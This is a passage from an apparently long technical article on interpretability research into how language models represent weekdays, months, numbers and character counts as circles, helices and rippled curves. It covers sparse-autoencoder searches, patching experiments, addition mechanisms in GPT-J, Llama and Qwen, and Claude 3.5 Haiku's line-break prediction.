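With ε = 0.1, points spread evenly around a perfect circle have a mixture index of about 0.22. The weekday feature in GPT-2 scored 0.475, so nearly half of its points fit in one band. Its separability index was 0.95 bits. Both scores are better than those of typical groups of features in the model, but the weekdays differ noticeably from an ideal circle.

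Part of the gap is unavoidable with only seven days. Seven equally common points at the corners of a regular heptagon have an index of 2/7, or 0.29, because a line can pass through two of them. By the strict definition, any finite set of exact points is a mixture, as the breeds of dog are. So whether the weekday circle is strictly irreducible depends on whether the model ever uses the space between the days.

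### Searching with a sparse autoencoder

An autoencoder with only two dictionary vectors for a circle would have to use both for nearly every point, and the sparsity penalty discourages that. It tends instead to learn many vectors spread around the circle, each covering a short arc. Ten evenly spaced vectors are 36 degrees apart, so neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.81. Opposite vectors have a similarity of −1, but a chain of similar neighbours connects them. This led Engels and colleagues to a four-step search:

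1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of one layer.
2. Group its dictionary vectors into clusters by cosine similarity.
3. Run text through the model and rebuild each activation from the vectors in one cluster, setting all others to zero. Skip activations that use none of the cluster's vectors.
4. Plot the rebuilt points along their principal components and look for shapes, or compute the two indices.

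On artificial data made of two circles in perpendicular planes, the method recovered both almost exactly.

For GPT-2, the researchers used an existing autoencoder with about 25,000 dictionary vectors at layer 7. They split the vectors into 1,000 clusters and looked at roughly 500 of them. For Mistral 7B, they trained their own autoencoders, each with 65,536 vectors. At layer 8, they linked every vector to its two nearest neighbours and removed links with a similarity below 0.5, which left about 2,700 clusters. They inspected about 2,000 of these by hand.

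Researchers found circles in GPT-2 for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order. In Mistral 7B they found only the days and the months. On the Mistral circles, tokens about the weekend fall between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" falls between December and January. The circles usually appear in the second and third principal components, because the first measures how strongly the feature is active. That strength also sets the circle's radius, so the whole shape is closer to a cone.

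The indices agree fairly well with visual inspection. When Engels and colleagues ranked all 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by S × (1 − M), the weekdays came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Combining the same two indices differently moved the months down to 105th.

In a 2024 post, *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, Mendel argues that the surprising part is the order of the points around the circle. Similar words tend to have similar vectors, so it is expected that the days lie close together or share a subspace. But seven points can go around a circle in 360 orders, ignoring the starting point and direction, and only one of these matches the calendar. Twelve points, one for each month, have about 20 million possible orders.

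Mendel also warns of a streetlight effect, in which people find two-dimensional shapes because they can see those in a plot. Engels and colleagues do not know why they found so few multi-dimensional features. Most such features may need more than two dimensions, the clustering may miss some, the researchers may have failed to recognise others, or there may not be many.

### A round shape in a flat plane

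The paper's original, blunter title, *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), started an argument about what "linear" means. Engels and colleagues now say in a footnote that their features are linear in one sense but not in another. Each circle lies in a flat, low-dimensional subspace, so a linear map can read off both of its coordinates. The circle is non-linear only in that its subspace has more than one dimension. The circles therefore do not show that models need non-linear decoders. Researchers disagree about how much this distinction matters, as part of a wider dispute over definitions.

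They adjust the superposition hypothesis to match. An activation is still a sum of many sparse features, but a matrix takes the place of each feature's direction:

x = Σ_i V_i f_i

Here f_i is an irreducible feature with a few coordinates, and V_i places it in its own subspace of the stream. Any direction in one subspace must be nearly perpendicular to any direction in another. They prove that the number of subspaces that can fit still grows exponentially with the width d, at least like exp(Cdδ²/k²), where k is the largest number of dimensions per feature, δ is the permitted overlap and C is a constant. Going from lines to planes divides the exponent in this lower bound by four. Their upper bound is much higher, so the actual reduction could be smaller.

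### Moving Monday

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that days and months form ordered circles even in small autoencoders trained only on word statistics. To find out whether language models use their circles, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". They paired each day with durations of one to seven days, for 49 prompts, and each month with durations of one to twelve months, for 144 prompts. They counted an answer as correct if the right day or month scored higher than all the others.

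| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

Guessing would give 7 correct answers on the weekday problems and 12 on the month problems. GPT-2 therefore can't do the arithmetic, even though it represents weekdays and months on circles. The two larger models fail when the same problem is written as plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

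The researchers then changed the day inside the model. At the token for the starting day, they took the five main principal components of the activations, the rows of a matrix W, and fitted a linear probe P that sends each activation to its day's place on a circle:

P W x ≈ circle(α) = (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

where α is the number of the day. For months, 12 replaces 7. To change the day to α′, they replaced the activation with

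x_new = x̄ + Wᵀ P⁺ (circle(α′) − P W x̄)

where x̄ is the average activation over all prompts and P⁺ is the pseudoinverse of P, which turns a point on the circle back into five coordinates. The new activation has the chosen place on the circle and is average in every other respect. This matters because the model may store the day in several places, and a second copy could cancel the effect of the change.

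They applied every possible change to every prompt, 294 changes for weekdays and 1,584 for months, and measured the gap in score between the original correct answer and the one that would be correct for the new day. For comparison, they also:

- replaced the whole activation with the one from a prompt that has the new day
- replaced only the five principal components and left everything else alone
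- replaced the whole activation with the average

In the early layers of both models, moving the point on the circle had almost as much effect as replacing the whole activation, especially for weekdays. It usually had more effect than replacing all five components, though this comparison somewhat favors the circle intervention, which removes any other copy of the original day, while replacing the five components leaves such copies in place. The effect drops off around layers 15 to 17, where attention copies the starting day to the last token and changes made afterward come too late.

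At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the new answer led the old one by an average of 2.58 logits, or odds of about 13 to 1. The probe had been fitted to these prompts, so Engels and colleagues repeated the test in the plane that the autoencoder search had found in ordinary text. The lead was 2.01 logits, or about 7 to 1. The autoencoder's plane also worked better at other layers. At layer 6 it gave a lead of 2.32 logits, while the probe from layer 8 had practically no effect. This is the best evidence that the circle found by the search is the one the model uses to produce its answers.

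They also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, on a grid of 100 angles and radii from 0 to 2. At layer 5 of Mistral 7B, the answer depended mostly on the angle, which suggests that later layers use the angle to determine the day.

### Is there anything between two days?

If the circle represents continuous time, late on Monday should lie between Monday and Tuesday. Engels and colleagues ran Mistral 7B on phrases such as "very late on Monday" and plotted the layer 30 activations in the plane where the weekdays form a circle. Early times lay closer to the previous day and late times closer to the next. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results. They concluded that the model can map intermediate times to their expected places, but they did not test whether these positions affect its output.

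Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether clock times shift weekday activations around the circle, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. The activations moved in the expected direction, but by 6.3 degrees at most, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Nearly all the information about the hour lay along another direction, almost perpendicular to the plane of the circle.

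They then used prompts that stop just before stating an hour, such as a sentence about when a train leaves on Wednesday. Moving the weekday's representation halfway to its neighbour's changed the predicted hour by about a minute. An equal push along the part of the early–late difference that points off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

When a prompt left it unclear which of two days was meant, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle along the radius to one of them, rather than to a point between them. Gupta and colleagues also looked at nearly 33,000 excerpts of web text that end in a weekday. After they subtracted the shift that each context applies equally to all seven days, the activations formed seven separate clusters.

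Moving a representation a given distance also affects later layers more when it lies between two days than when it lies close to one. Measured along the circle, the effect was 3.7 times as large in Llama, 6.7 times in Mistral 7B and only 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL. The circle seems to function as seven separate states in a ring. If so, weekdays are much like the breeds of dog, except that they have an order, which neither index measures. A concept with continuous values, such as colour, might behave differently.

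### Changing the answer without turning the circle

The interventions establish that later layers take the starting day from the circle, but not that the model adds two days by moving two sevenths of the way around it. A lookup table could also take the starting day from the circle.

Such a table needs one neuron for each of the 49 pairs of day and duration. Suppose a neuron for "Monday, two" adds the point's dot product with Monday's direction on the circle to a signal that is 1 if the duration is two and 0 otherwise, and fires if the total exceeds 1.8. The total is 2 for the right pair, 1.62 for a neighbouring day with the same duration, and at most 1 for any other duration. Only the right neuron fires, and its output can raise the score of "Wednesday". Moving the point from Monday to Tuesday changes the answer to "Thursday", even though the model doesn't rotate the point to compute it.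 The grid of points doesn't rule out this kind of method either, because a point's angle alone determines which of the seven days has the largest dot product with it.

Engels and colleagues found a hint of rotation. They used regression to remove everything at the last token of Mistral 7B that depends on the starting day alone or the duration alone. At layer 25, what remained formed a clear circle for the answer. They suggest that the model may use a trigonometric method known from small networks trained on modular addition, but they did not trace such a method in Mistral. The circle could also come from a step that only stores the result.

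Mistral 7B's mistakes fit poorly with a simple rotation. Seven days is a full turn of the circle, which leaves every point where it was, so seven days from Monday ought to be the easiest question. Mistral 7B got all seven questions of this type wrong, answering "Sunday" for Monday. Of its other eleven mistakes, ten involved durations of four to six days. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) later found that Llama 3.1 8B first adds the numbers in base 10 and then converts the sum to a month. For six months after August, it adds 8 + 6 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

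## Numbers on several circles, and how models add

If Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8, we need to understand how it adds to understand its calendar arithmetic. A single circle suits the months because they repeat, but numbers keep growing. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that models represent numbers by combining a line with several circles of different sizes. They call this shape a generalised helix.

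### A line and four circles

The experiments used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. All three models have a single token for every number up to at least 361, so each of these numbers has one activation per layer. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

To look for structure, they ran GPT-J on the numbers up to 360 and took the Fourier transform of the activations after the first layer, which measures how strongly the activations repeat at each period. There were spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. The first principal component also rose almost in a straight line from 0 to 99. They therefore modelled the activation for a number a as

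activation ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

where C is a matrix found by regression. The bracket holds nine numbers, one for the line and two for each circle, and they stand in for an activation with 4,096 coordinates. (The sine for period 2 is zero at every whole number.) Kantamneni and Tegmark included period 100 partly because people count in tens. The choice of periods is a little delicate, since the spike at 2 vanished when they added one more number to the sample.

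Spikes alone are weak evidence that a model can use the periods. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found spikes at 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, in older word vectors, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. They prove that a spike at period 10 is necessary for a linear probe to find a number's last digit, but not sufficient. Suppose a model places each number on a line at r + Bm, where r is the last digit and m is the number without its last digit. If B is 0.01, the numbers below 1,000 that end in 7 lie between 7 and 8, and a probe can easily pick them out. If B is 5, 7 and 12 land on the same point. The total strength of the period-10 signal is the same in both cases, because it depends only on the average position of the numbers with each last digit. In their experiments, an LSTM, an older type of network, had a larger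 spike at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text, but probes on the LSTM did no better than guessing at the last digit.

Patching is a stronger test. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on one sum, replaced the activation at the first number with the helix's prediction for a different number, and measured how much the logit of the new correct answer rose. The table gives the rise at the best layer.

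| Replacement | a + b | a − 23 | a × 1.5 | a ÷ 5, rounded down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real activation | 8.34 | 7.45 | 7.86 | 5.48 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 7.05 | 5.16 | 4.55 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 | 6.52 | 4.85 | 4.25 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 | 6.16 | 6.65 | 5.24 |
| Polynomial of degree nine | 3.09 | 2.93 | 4.84 | 4.55 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix keeps most of the effect of the real activation and does better than the nine principal components. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order has no such effect, so the formula's flexibility doesn't explain the result. For multiplication and division, the principal components do better, so the activations contain information about numbers that the helix leaves out.

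### Six plus eight as angles

On a circle with period T, increasing a number by 1 turns its point by 360/T degrees. Adding two numbers means adding their angles and dropping any full turns.

| Period | Angle of 6 | Angle of 8 | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | even |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | remainder 4 |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 144° | last digit 4 |
| 100 | 21.6° | 28.8° | 50.4° | 14 |

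The circle with period 100 gives each number from 0 to 99 its own position, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise can turn 14 into 13 or 15. Circles with shorter periods separate neighbours more widely, by 36 degrees for period 10 and 180 degrees for period 2. A straight line has the same weakness as the circle with period 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number activations that explained 99.7% of the variance, then added numbers by adding their positions on it. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time.

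Combining several circles makes errors of 10 likely. Suppose a model scores each candidate answer n by summing cos(2π(n − 14)/T) over the four periods. The right answer, 14, scores 4. Its neighbours 13 and 15 score only 1.1, but 4 and 24 score 3.8 because they differ from 14 only on the largest circle. GPT-J's errors fit this pattern. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Forgotten carries were not the cause, since answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits added up to more than 10.

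### Where the multiplication comes from

A model stores an angle α as the pair cos α and sin α, and adding two angles stored this way takes multiplication:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

No affine map can replace these products. For example, on the circle with period 10, let a and b each be 0 or 5. The cosine for a + b is 1 when a and b are equal and −1 when they differ. This is the earlier problem of four points that no line can separate by value.

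Three parts of a transformer can supply the products. A gated MLP multiplies two functions of its input directly. An attention head multiplies value vectors by weights that depend on other activations. A plain MLP can use the identity

xy = ¼[(x + y)² − (x − y)²]

since its neurons first form sums such as x + y, and a curved activation function can then approximate the squares.

In GPT-J, which has plain MLPs, the MLPs at the last token do most of the computation for addition. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to that token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert this helix into scores for the possible answers. This method is called the Clock algorithm. At some layers, the helix for the sum reproduced the effect of the last token's activation better than 27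 principal components did. About 1% of the MLP neurons were enough to solve 80% of the problems, and waves with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 described most of what these neurons responded to.

How the model combines two helices into one is still unclear. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that it uses the cosine formula, but they could not isolate the calculation. Small networks sometimes use a different method, the Pizza algorithm, to add numbers on the same kind of circles, so finding circles doesn't show which method a model uses. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a study of a small transformer trained on arithmetic, the input to one MLP neuron almost perfectly matched the wave that an existing theory of modular addition predicts. This result is closer to a full mechanism, but in a much simpler model. The evidence for the Clock algorithm is weaker in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, perhaps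 because Llama has gated MLPs.

### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues trace the missing step in Llama. They asked the model about months, weekdays and hours, with offsets of up to two full cycles. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Offsets up to one cycle | All offsets | Answer in the same cycle | Answer past the end of the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 82 | 65 | 100 | 55 |
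| Weekdays | 92 | 71 | 95 | 65 |
| Hours | 97 | 71 | 100 | 61 |

Nearly all the errors come from questions whose answer lies past December, Sunday or midnight, such as which month is four months after November. If the model worked by turning around a circle of months, that question would be no harder than which month is four months after January.

To find where the model computes the answer, Feucht and colleagues trained small subspaces, each of which let them change one part of a question by patching. At the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the starting month with 93% success and the offset with 98%. Right after this MLP, swapping the starting month mostly failed, but they could swap the answer. Starting months form a circle at their own token throughout, whereas a circle for the answer appears at the last token only in layers 22 to 25, well after the model has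 combined the two inputs.

Patching between tasks showed that the model has computed the ordinary sum at layer 18, even in questions about months. When the researchers patched the result of "6+8=" into any question about months, the model tended to answer "February". This worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without patching, and the same method worked at least 40% of the time for weekdays and hours. Patching from "six months after August" into an addition problem made the model output 14. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, even though the answer to both is March.

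The model often raised the probability of 114 along with that of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs the hundreds digit for calendar questions. The geometry fits this, because 14 and 114 sit at the same point on every circle whose period divides 100.

When the model answered a question about months wrongly, patching still recovered the correct sum in 63% of interventions. Asked for the month twenty months after October, for instance, the model had computed 30 but failed to convert it to June. Many of its mistakes must therefore occur when it converts the number to a month, a step whose workings Feucht and colleagues did not analyse.

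### Twenty-eight neurons

In layer 18's MLP, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, do most of the adding, and the model uses them for both calendar tasks and ordinary addition. Removing them cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that MLP cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group adds its output along the circle with the same period. When Feucht and colleagues removed only the two neurons with period 2, the model's predictions spread to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity, as expected if the small circles distinguish neighbouring numbers.

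On the calendar tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons use the gated MLP to multiply two factors, one that depends on the starting point and one that depends on the offset. In one neuron with period 5, the gate is active when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the other factor responds when the offset is one more than a multiple of five. The outputs of the neurons in a group add up to a vector that points at the correct angle.

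Such a neuron could be part of a trigonometric calculation or a rule of thumb about remainders. Nikankin and colleagues had argued that models solve arithmetic with a collection of such rules rather than a single algorithm. The two accounts may partly be different descriptions of the same computation, because enough rules about remainders, spread evenly around a circle, add angles.

Feucht and colleagues trained probes for the sine and cosine of the sum on addition problems, then used them to set the angles on these circles at layer 18 to those of another number. This changed the answers to calendar questions too, but they had to make the circles ten times larger than normal. Activations that extreme don't occur in ordinary use, which weakens the evidence that the circles control the answer. The need for them also suggests that later layers rely on other information as well. Results varied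 between prompts, with steering working for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failing on "three months after January". *Algorithms in a real LLM*, an independent reproduction, reports that the model gave the intended answer 60% of the time on addition, 55% on weekdays and 65% on months.

When Feucht and colleagues patched representations from weekday prompts into addition prompts, the sums came out four too high, as if Monday were day 5. But steering worked best with Saturday as day 0. The researchers say they do not understand how the model numbers the days.

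A model therefore doesn't necessarily compute with the shapes found in its representations. Models do arrange the months in a circle, and changing a point on such a circle changes the answer, but in Llama the circle holds the starting month and the addition happens elsewhere. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post by Goodfire, the company behind much of this work, describes the addition step as a module that manipulates circular representations of numbers. These circles are for counting in tens, not in twelves as the calendar would suggest.

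### Carrying digit by digit

A model that writes a sum one digit at a time starts with the highest digit, which can depend on carries from all the digits to its right. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 problems, each a sum of three ten-digit numbers, and studied the activations in the last layer.

They propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity. If r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on, this quantity is

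Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

and the true carry is Φ rounded down. For the hundreds digit of 148 + 129 + 122, the tens add up to 8 and the units to 19, so Φ is 0.8 + 0.19 = 0.99 and the carry is 0. The total is 399. Adding just one more makes Φ exactly 1 and the total 400.

If the model's estimate of Φ contains random noise, errors should be common near whole numbers and rare halfway between them. Wen and colleagues found this pattern. A statistical model with normally distributed noise and a standard deviation of about 0.05 explained 80% of the variation in the rate of off-by-one errors. With that much noise, the digit in the example would be wrong about 42% of the time, compared with about 2% at Φ = 0.9.

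In the last layer, the activations form ten clusters, one for each output digit, and each cluster divides according to the incoming carry. Activations for columns with the same digit sum form a path across clusters. For example, when a column's digits add up to 1, its activations fall in the cluster for 1, 2 or 3, depending on whether the carry is 0, 1 or 2. Most errors lie in the gaps along these paths. Wen and colleagues could turn one digit into the next by pushing an activation along a path, and activations near a gap needed a smaller push. But in the last layer, a push in the direction from the average activation for "4" to the average for "5" would turn a 4 into a 5 whether or not the model represents a continuous carry, so the pattern of errors is better evidence that it does.

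Even when the model answered wrongly, its internal representations held information about the correct answer. The researchers trained one probe for the column's digit sum and another for Φ, and corrected digits that were inconsistent with both. This raised accuracy from 86.3% to 89.6%. Supplying the true carry instead of the probe's estimate raised the accuracy of an earlier variant of the method from 86.7% to 96.0%, so the carry is the main source of error. But a simple probe for the correct digit reached 89.1%, so the improvement depends little on this particular account of the geometry.

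These results seem to contradict those for GPT-J, whose errors of 10 had nothing to do with carrying. The tokens probably explain the difference. GPT-J produces a whole answer as one token, which can be decoded from its circles without a separate carry, while Qwen3 has to generate each digit separately. The two accounts also place the digits differently. A circle with period 10 puts 9 next to 0, but Wen and colleagues find them far apart. However, they looked at the last layer, where activations already have to point towards particular output tokens.

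Larger models make similar mistakes. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested several leading models on long additions and found that most errors came from misaligning the numbers or misjudging a close carry, where the digits add up to 9 or 10. These two types made up 87.9% of errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% by GPT-5 and 92.4% by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The continuous-carry account does not extend to multiplication, at least in small models, where *Close enough?* (2026) found that errors were not concentrated near carry boundaries. In Qwen models, wrong digits often had the right parity, as expected if the period-2 circle were the most reliable, but Llama and Gemma models of similar size showed no such effect.

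### Which shape, and whose?

A good fit to a helix doesn't rule out other shapes. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, compared six shapes against a smooth curve without circles, in the same three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark used. They scored each shape by its marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over all the ways of placing the shape. This score penalises shapes that could fit almost anything.

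Kumar and colleagues studied 108 concepts in addition and multiplication, such as the operands, the carries and the digits of the answer, at the last token before the answer. In all 338 comparisons with a clear winner, either a ribbon (their term for a helix whose radius changes with the number) or a torus, which combines two circles, fit best. The plain helix never won clearly, but the one they tested had only one period, while Kantamneni and Tegmark's has four. The result is therefore better evidence that extra terms are needed than that one account is right and the other wrong. Kumar and colleagues call it a refinement.

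They also checked whether each shape belongs to the concept under study or comes from a related one. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer depends entirely on 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for that digit may be detecting the 21. The researchers removed the directions of related concepts and fitted the shapes again. By their rule, 81% of 1,330 shapes were inherited from related concepts. The rule is strict, because a shape counts as a concept's own only if its lead over the smooth curve grows after the removal, so a shape that keeps most of its lead still counts as inherited.

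Finally, they removed the directions that a shape occupies, five at most, and accuracy fell by 7.7 percentage points on average. Removing the whole subspace found by the probe lowered it by 12.6 points, so the shapes account for about 61% of the effect. In Llama the figure was only 42%. Of the 1,330 cases, 46 passed all the tests: the probe could detect the concept, the shape had strong support and was the concept's own, and removing it changed the output. Inherited shapes affected the output about as often as the others, so a model can use a shape even if the researcher has attached it to the wrong concept.

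### Giving a model the helix

If the helix helps a model add, a model that gets it early should learn faster. Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026), in *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, tested this by training small models on web text in which 2% of the tokens were addition problems with numbers up to 999. During part of the training, they added a penalty of

λ(1 − ⟨K, K′⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖))

to the usual loss. K is a table of the dot products between the model's activations for every pair of numbers, after subtracting the mean, K′ is the same table for points on an ideal helix, and λ sets the strength. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two tables. The penalty therefore pulls the numbers into the shape of a helix but leaves the model free to choose where in its activation space to put it.

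In a model with 53 million parameters, accuracy on unseen problems rose from 18.4% to 69.9%. These figures are averages over all of training, so they mostly reflect faster learning. With four times as much training, the gap was smaller, at 68.7% against 85.1%. A helix with the numbers in the wrong order did not improve accuracy.

Another test shows that the model uses the positions it receives. Hong and colleagues kept some three-digit numbers out of all the addition problems. The model added the excluded numbers from 700 to 999 correctly 99% of the time with the helix, and at most about 11% of the time without it. When the researchers gave one number the coordinates of another, the model nearly always answered as if it had been given the second number.

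The experiment gives less support to the claim that a helix best describes how models store numbers. One circle per digit worked almost as well, averaging 84.9% accuracy against 88.2% for the helix in a setting with more arithmetic. Splitting numbers into single-digit tokens also sped up learning about as much as the best imposed shape, and adding the helix to those tokens helped little. Hong and colleagues conclude that the helix supplies place value, which a model would otherwise have to learn when each number is a single token.

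Whether the helix helps also depends on the operation. In a larger model, OLMo-2-7B, fine-tuned on three operations at once, the helix raised accuracy on addition and subtraction by 12 to 21 points at two early checkpoints but lowered accuracy on multiplication by 11 to 12 points.

In the Clock algorithm, the model builds a helix for the sum at the last token. But imposing such a helix on the token that predicts the answer lowered average accuracy from 63.9% to 31.9%. This is some evidence against the algorithm, though it doesn't prove that trained models lack such a helix, since a shape that arises at the right layer may do harm when forced on the model during training. The result does show that the benefit comes from arranging the numbers being added.

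A model can also arrange its representations in the right shape without learning a general method. In OLMo-2-7B, the geometry of numbers and months reached half its final strength after 21 billion training tokens, but the ability to count forward through them took 84 or 630 billion tokens to reach half strength, depending on the concept. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes training that made the last digit of a sum easy for a probe to find in a model's activations, but the model's accuracy still collapsed on numbers with more digits.

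## Counting characters to decide where a line ends

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model from Anthropic, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model computes directly with curves in its internal representations. Its layers build one curve, rotate it onto another, and use the match to decide whether to break the line. In Llama's calendar arithmetic, by contrast, the circle of months only holds an input, and the addition happens elsewhere.

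### Room for "tin" but not for "aluminum"

Old emails, source code and court rulings often limit each line to a fixed number of characters, and a model trained on them has to predict the newline token in the right places. In one of the test prompts the limit is 50 characters, and the current line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. The next word should be "aluminum", which would bring the line to 51 characters with its space, so the model should start a new line first. If the atomic number is 50, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to 46 and fits.

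A person can see how much room is left, but the model receives only token numbers, which don't include each token's length in characters. It has to count the characters in the current line, infer the width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining room with the length of a word it hasn't written yet. The earlier lines don't determine the exact width. The first has 49 characters and had no room for " the", so the limit is between 49 and 52, and at 52 "aluminum" would fit. Haiku gives the newline a probability of 79%.

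For larger tests, Gurnee and colleagues removed the newlines from a collection of prose and put in new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted the newlines correctly with high probability at every width.

### A curve that passes for a line

A linear probe after layer 1 (the second layer, since numbering starts at zero) predicts the number of characters since the last newline with an R² of 0.985. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150, however, the averages traced a twisting curve rather than the straight line that the probe's accuracy suggests. Six principal components capture 95% of the variance in these averages, and in the first three the curve resembles a helix.

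The two findings are compatible, because a curve can advance steadily in one direction while it winds around in others. On the helix (cos t, sin t, t), a probe that uses only the third coordinate recovers t perfectly but doesn't capture the circle in the first two. A linear probe can therefore score highly even when the points don't lie on a line.

The researchers found the curve with a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but covers several layers at once. Ten of its 10 million features respond to the character count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from about 45 to 65. Usually two are active at once, and those for higher counts cover wider ranges. Activations rebuilt from these ten features alone follow almost the same curve, with slight kinks at the features. The features resemble place cells, which are mouse neurons that each fire when the animal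 is in a particular place.

Two experiments show that the model uses this six-dimensional subspace. Removing it from one early layer raised the prediction loss considerably where the next token was a newline, but had little effect elsewhere. The researchers also changed the count in the aluminum prompt by replacing each activation a with

a_new = a − μ_42 + μ_c

where μ_c is the average activation for a count of c. They did this in three neighbouring early layers at the last token, and made a matching change at the token before it so that the two counts stayed consistent. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to make Haiku break the line or continue it.

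### Why not a line, and why not 150 directions

If 150 character counts were arranged along a straight line, later layers would find neighbouring counts hard to distinguish, because normalisation keeps only a vector's direction. Suppose the count n sits at the point (1, n). Measured from the origin, counts 1 and 2 are 18 degrees apart, but counts 149 and 150 are only 0.003 degrees apart. Moving or stretching the line can spread the counts more evenly, but the line never covers more than 180 degrees, or about 1.2 degrees per count. A curve that winds through several dimensions can keep neighbouring counts further apart without making any vector very long.

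Gurnee and colleagues also argue that a model can't easily use a dot product to compare two positions on a straight line, because the product of two numbers doesn't peak where they match. A count of 48 and a width of 50 give 2,400, whereas a count of 30 and a width of 100 give 3,000, although the second line of text has far more room left. This argument is weaker than the one about precision. If the query is (n, 1) and the key is (1, −k), where n is the count and k is the width, their dot product is n − k, which rises as the end of the line of text approaches. A straight line plus one constant coordinate would therefore be enough for a crude boundary detector.

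At the other extreme, the model could give every count its own perpendicular direction. This would use 150 dimensions. It would also make all mistakes equally large, since 42 would be as far from 43 as from 142. This matters because the model's estimate of the count is noisy. Probes trained on the model's representations after layer 1 to pick the count out of the 150 possibilities were typically off by 5 characters.

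### Where the ripples come from

The best arrangement would make each count similar to its neighbours and unrelated to all others. This is easy with 150 dimensions, but with only a few, the curve has to fold back on itself, and counts that should be unrelated end up with similarities above or below zero. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing, after the oscillations that follow a sharp peak in signal processing.

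Their explanation is easiest to follow if the counts go around a circle, so that there are no ends to deal with. The desired similarity between two counts is then a narrow peak, and any such function is a sum of cosine waves. Each wave costs two dimensions, a cosine and a sine, apart from the constant, which costs one. The best approximation in a few dimensions keeps the largest waves and drops the rest. For a very narrow peak the slowest waves are about equally large, so five dimensions give approximately

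similarity(θ) = (1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

where θ is the angle between two counts on the circle. For 150 counts, this works out as follows.

| Characters apart | 0 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 1 | 0.65 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |

The waves would cancel everywhere outside the peak if all of them were included, but two waves cancel only partly, so the similarity drops below zero and then comes back up. The same formula describes the shape of the curve, which goes once around one circle while it goes twice around another. In a three-dimensional view, the faster circle makes the slower one ripple. The helix for numbers is also built from circles of different speeds, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100.

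Haiku's average activations, the probes' weights and the ten dictionary vectors all show this pattern, with similarities that go from positive to negative and back to positive. The pattern grows stronger from layer 0 to layer 3 as the estimate of the count becomes more precise. A sum of waves explains at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of principal components, even though it doesn't account for the features widening at higher counts.

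The ripples also appeared in a simulation that involved no language. Gurnee and colleagues placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, made each attract its six nearest neighbours on either side and repel all the others, and let them settle. In three dimensions, the points settle into a curve like the seam of a baseball. Modell and colleagues had found the same shape in models' representations of colours, dates and years.

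The paper calls rippled curves optimal, which is true for the similarity pattern and number of dimensions the researchers chose. The paper doesn't show that training solves this particular problem. Another derivation starts from word statistics instead of a desired similarity pattern.

### Straight pieces that add up to a curve

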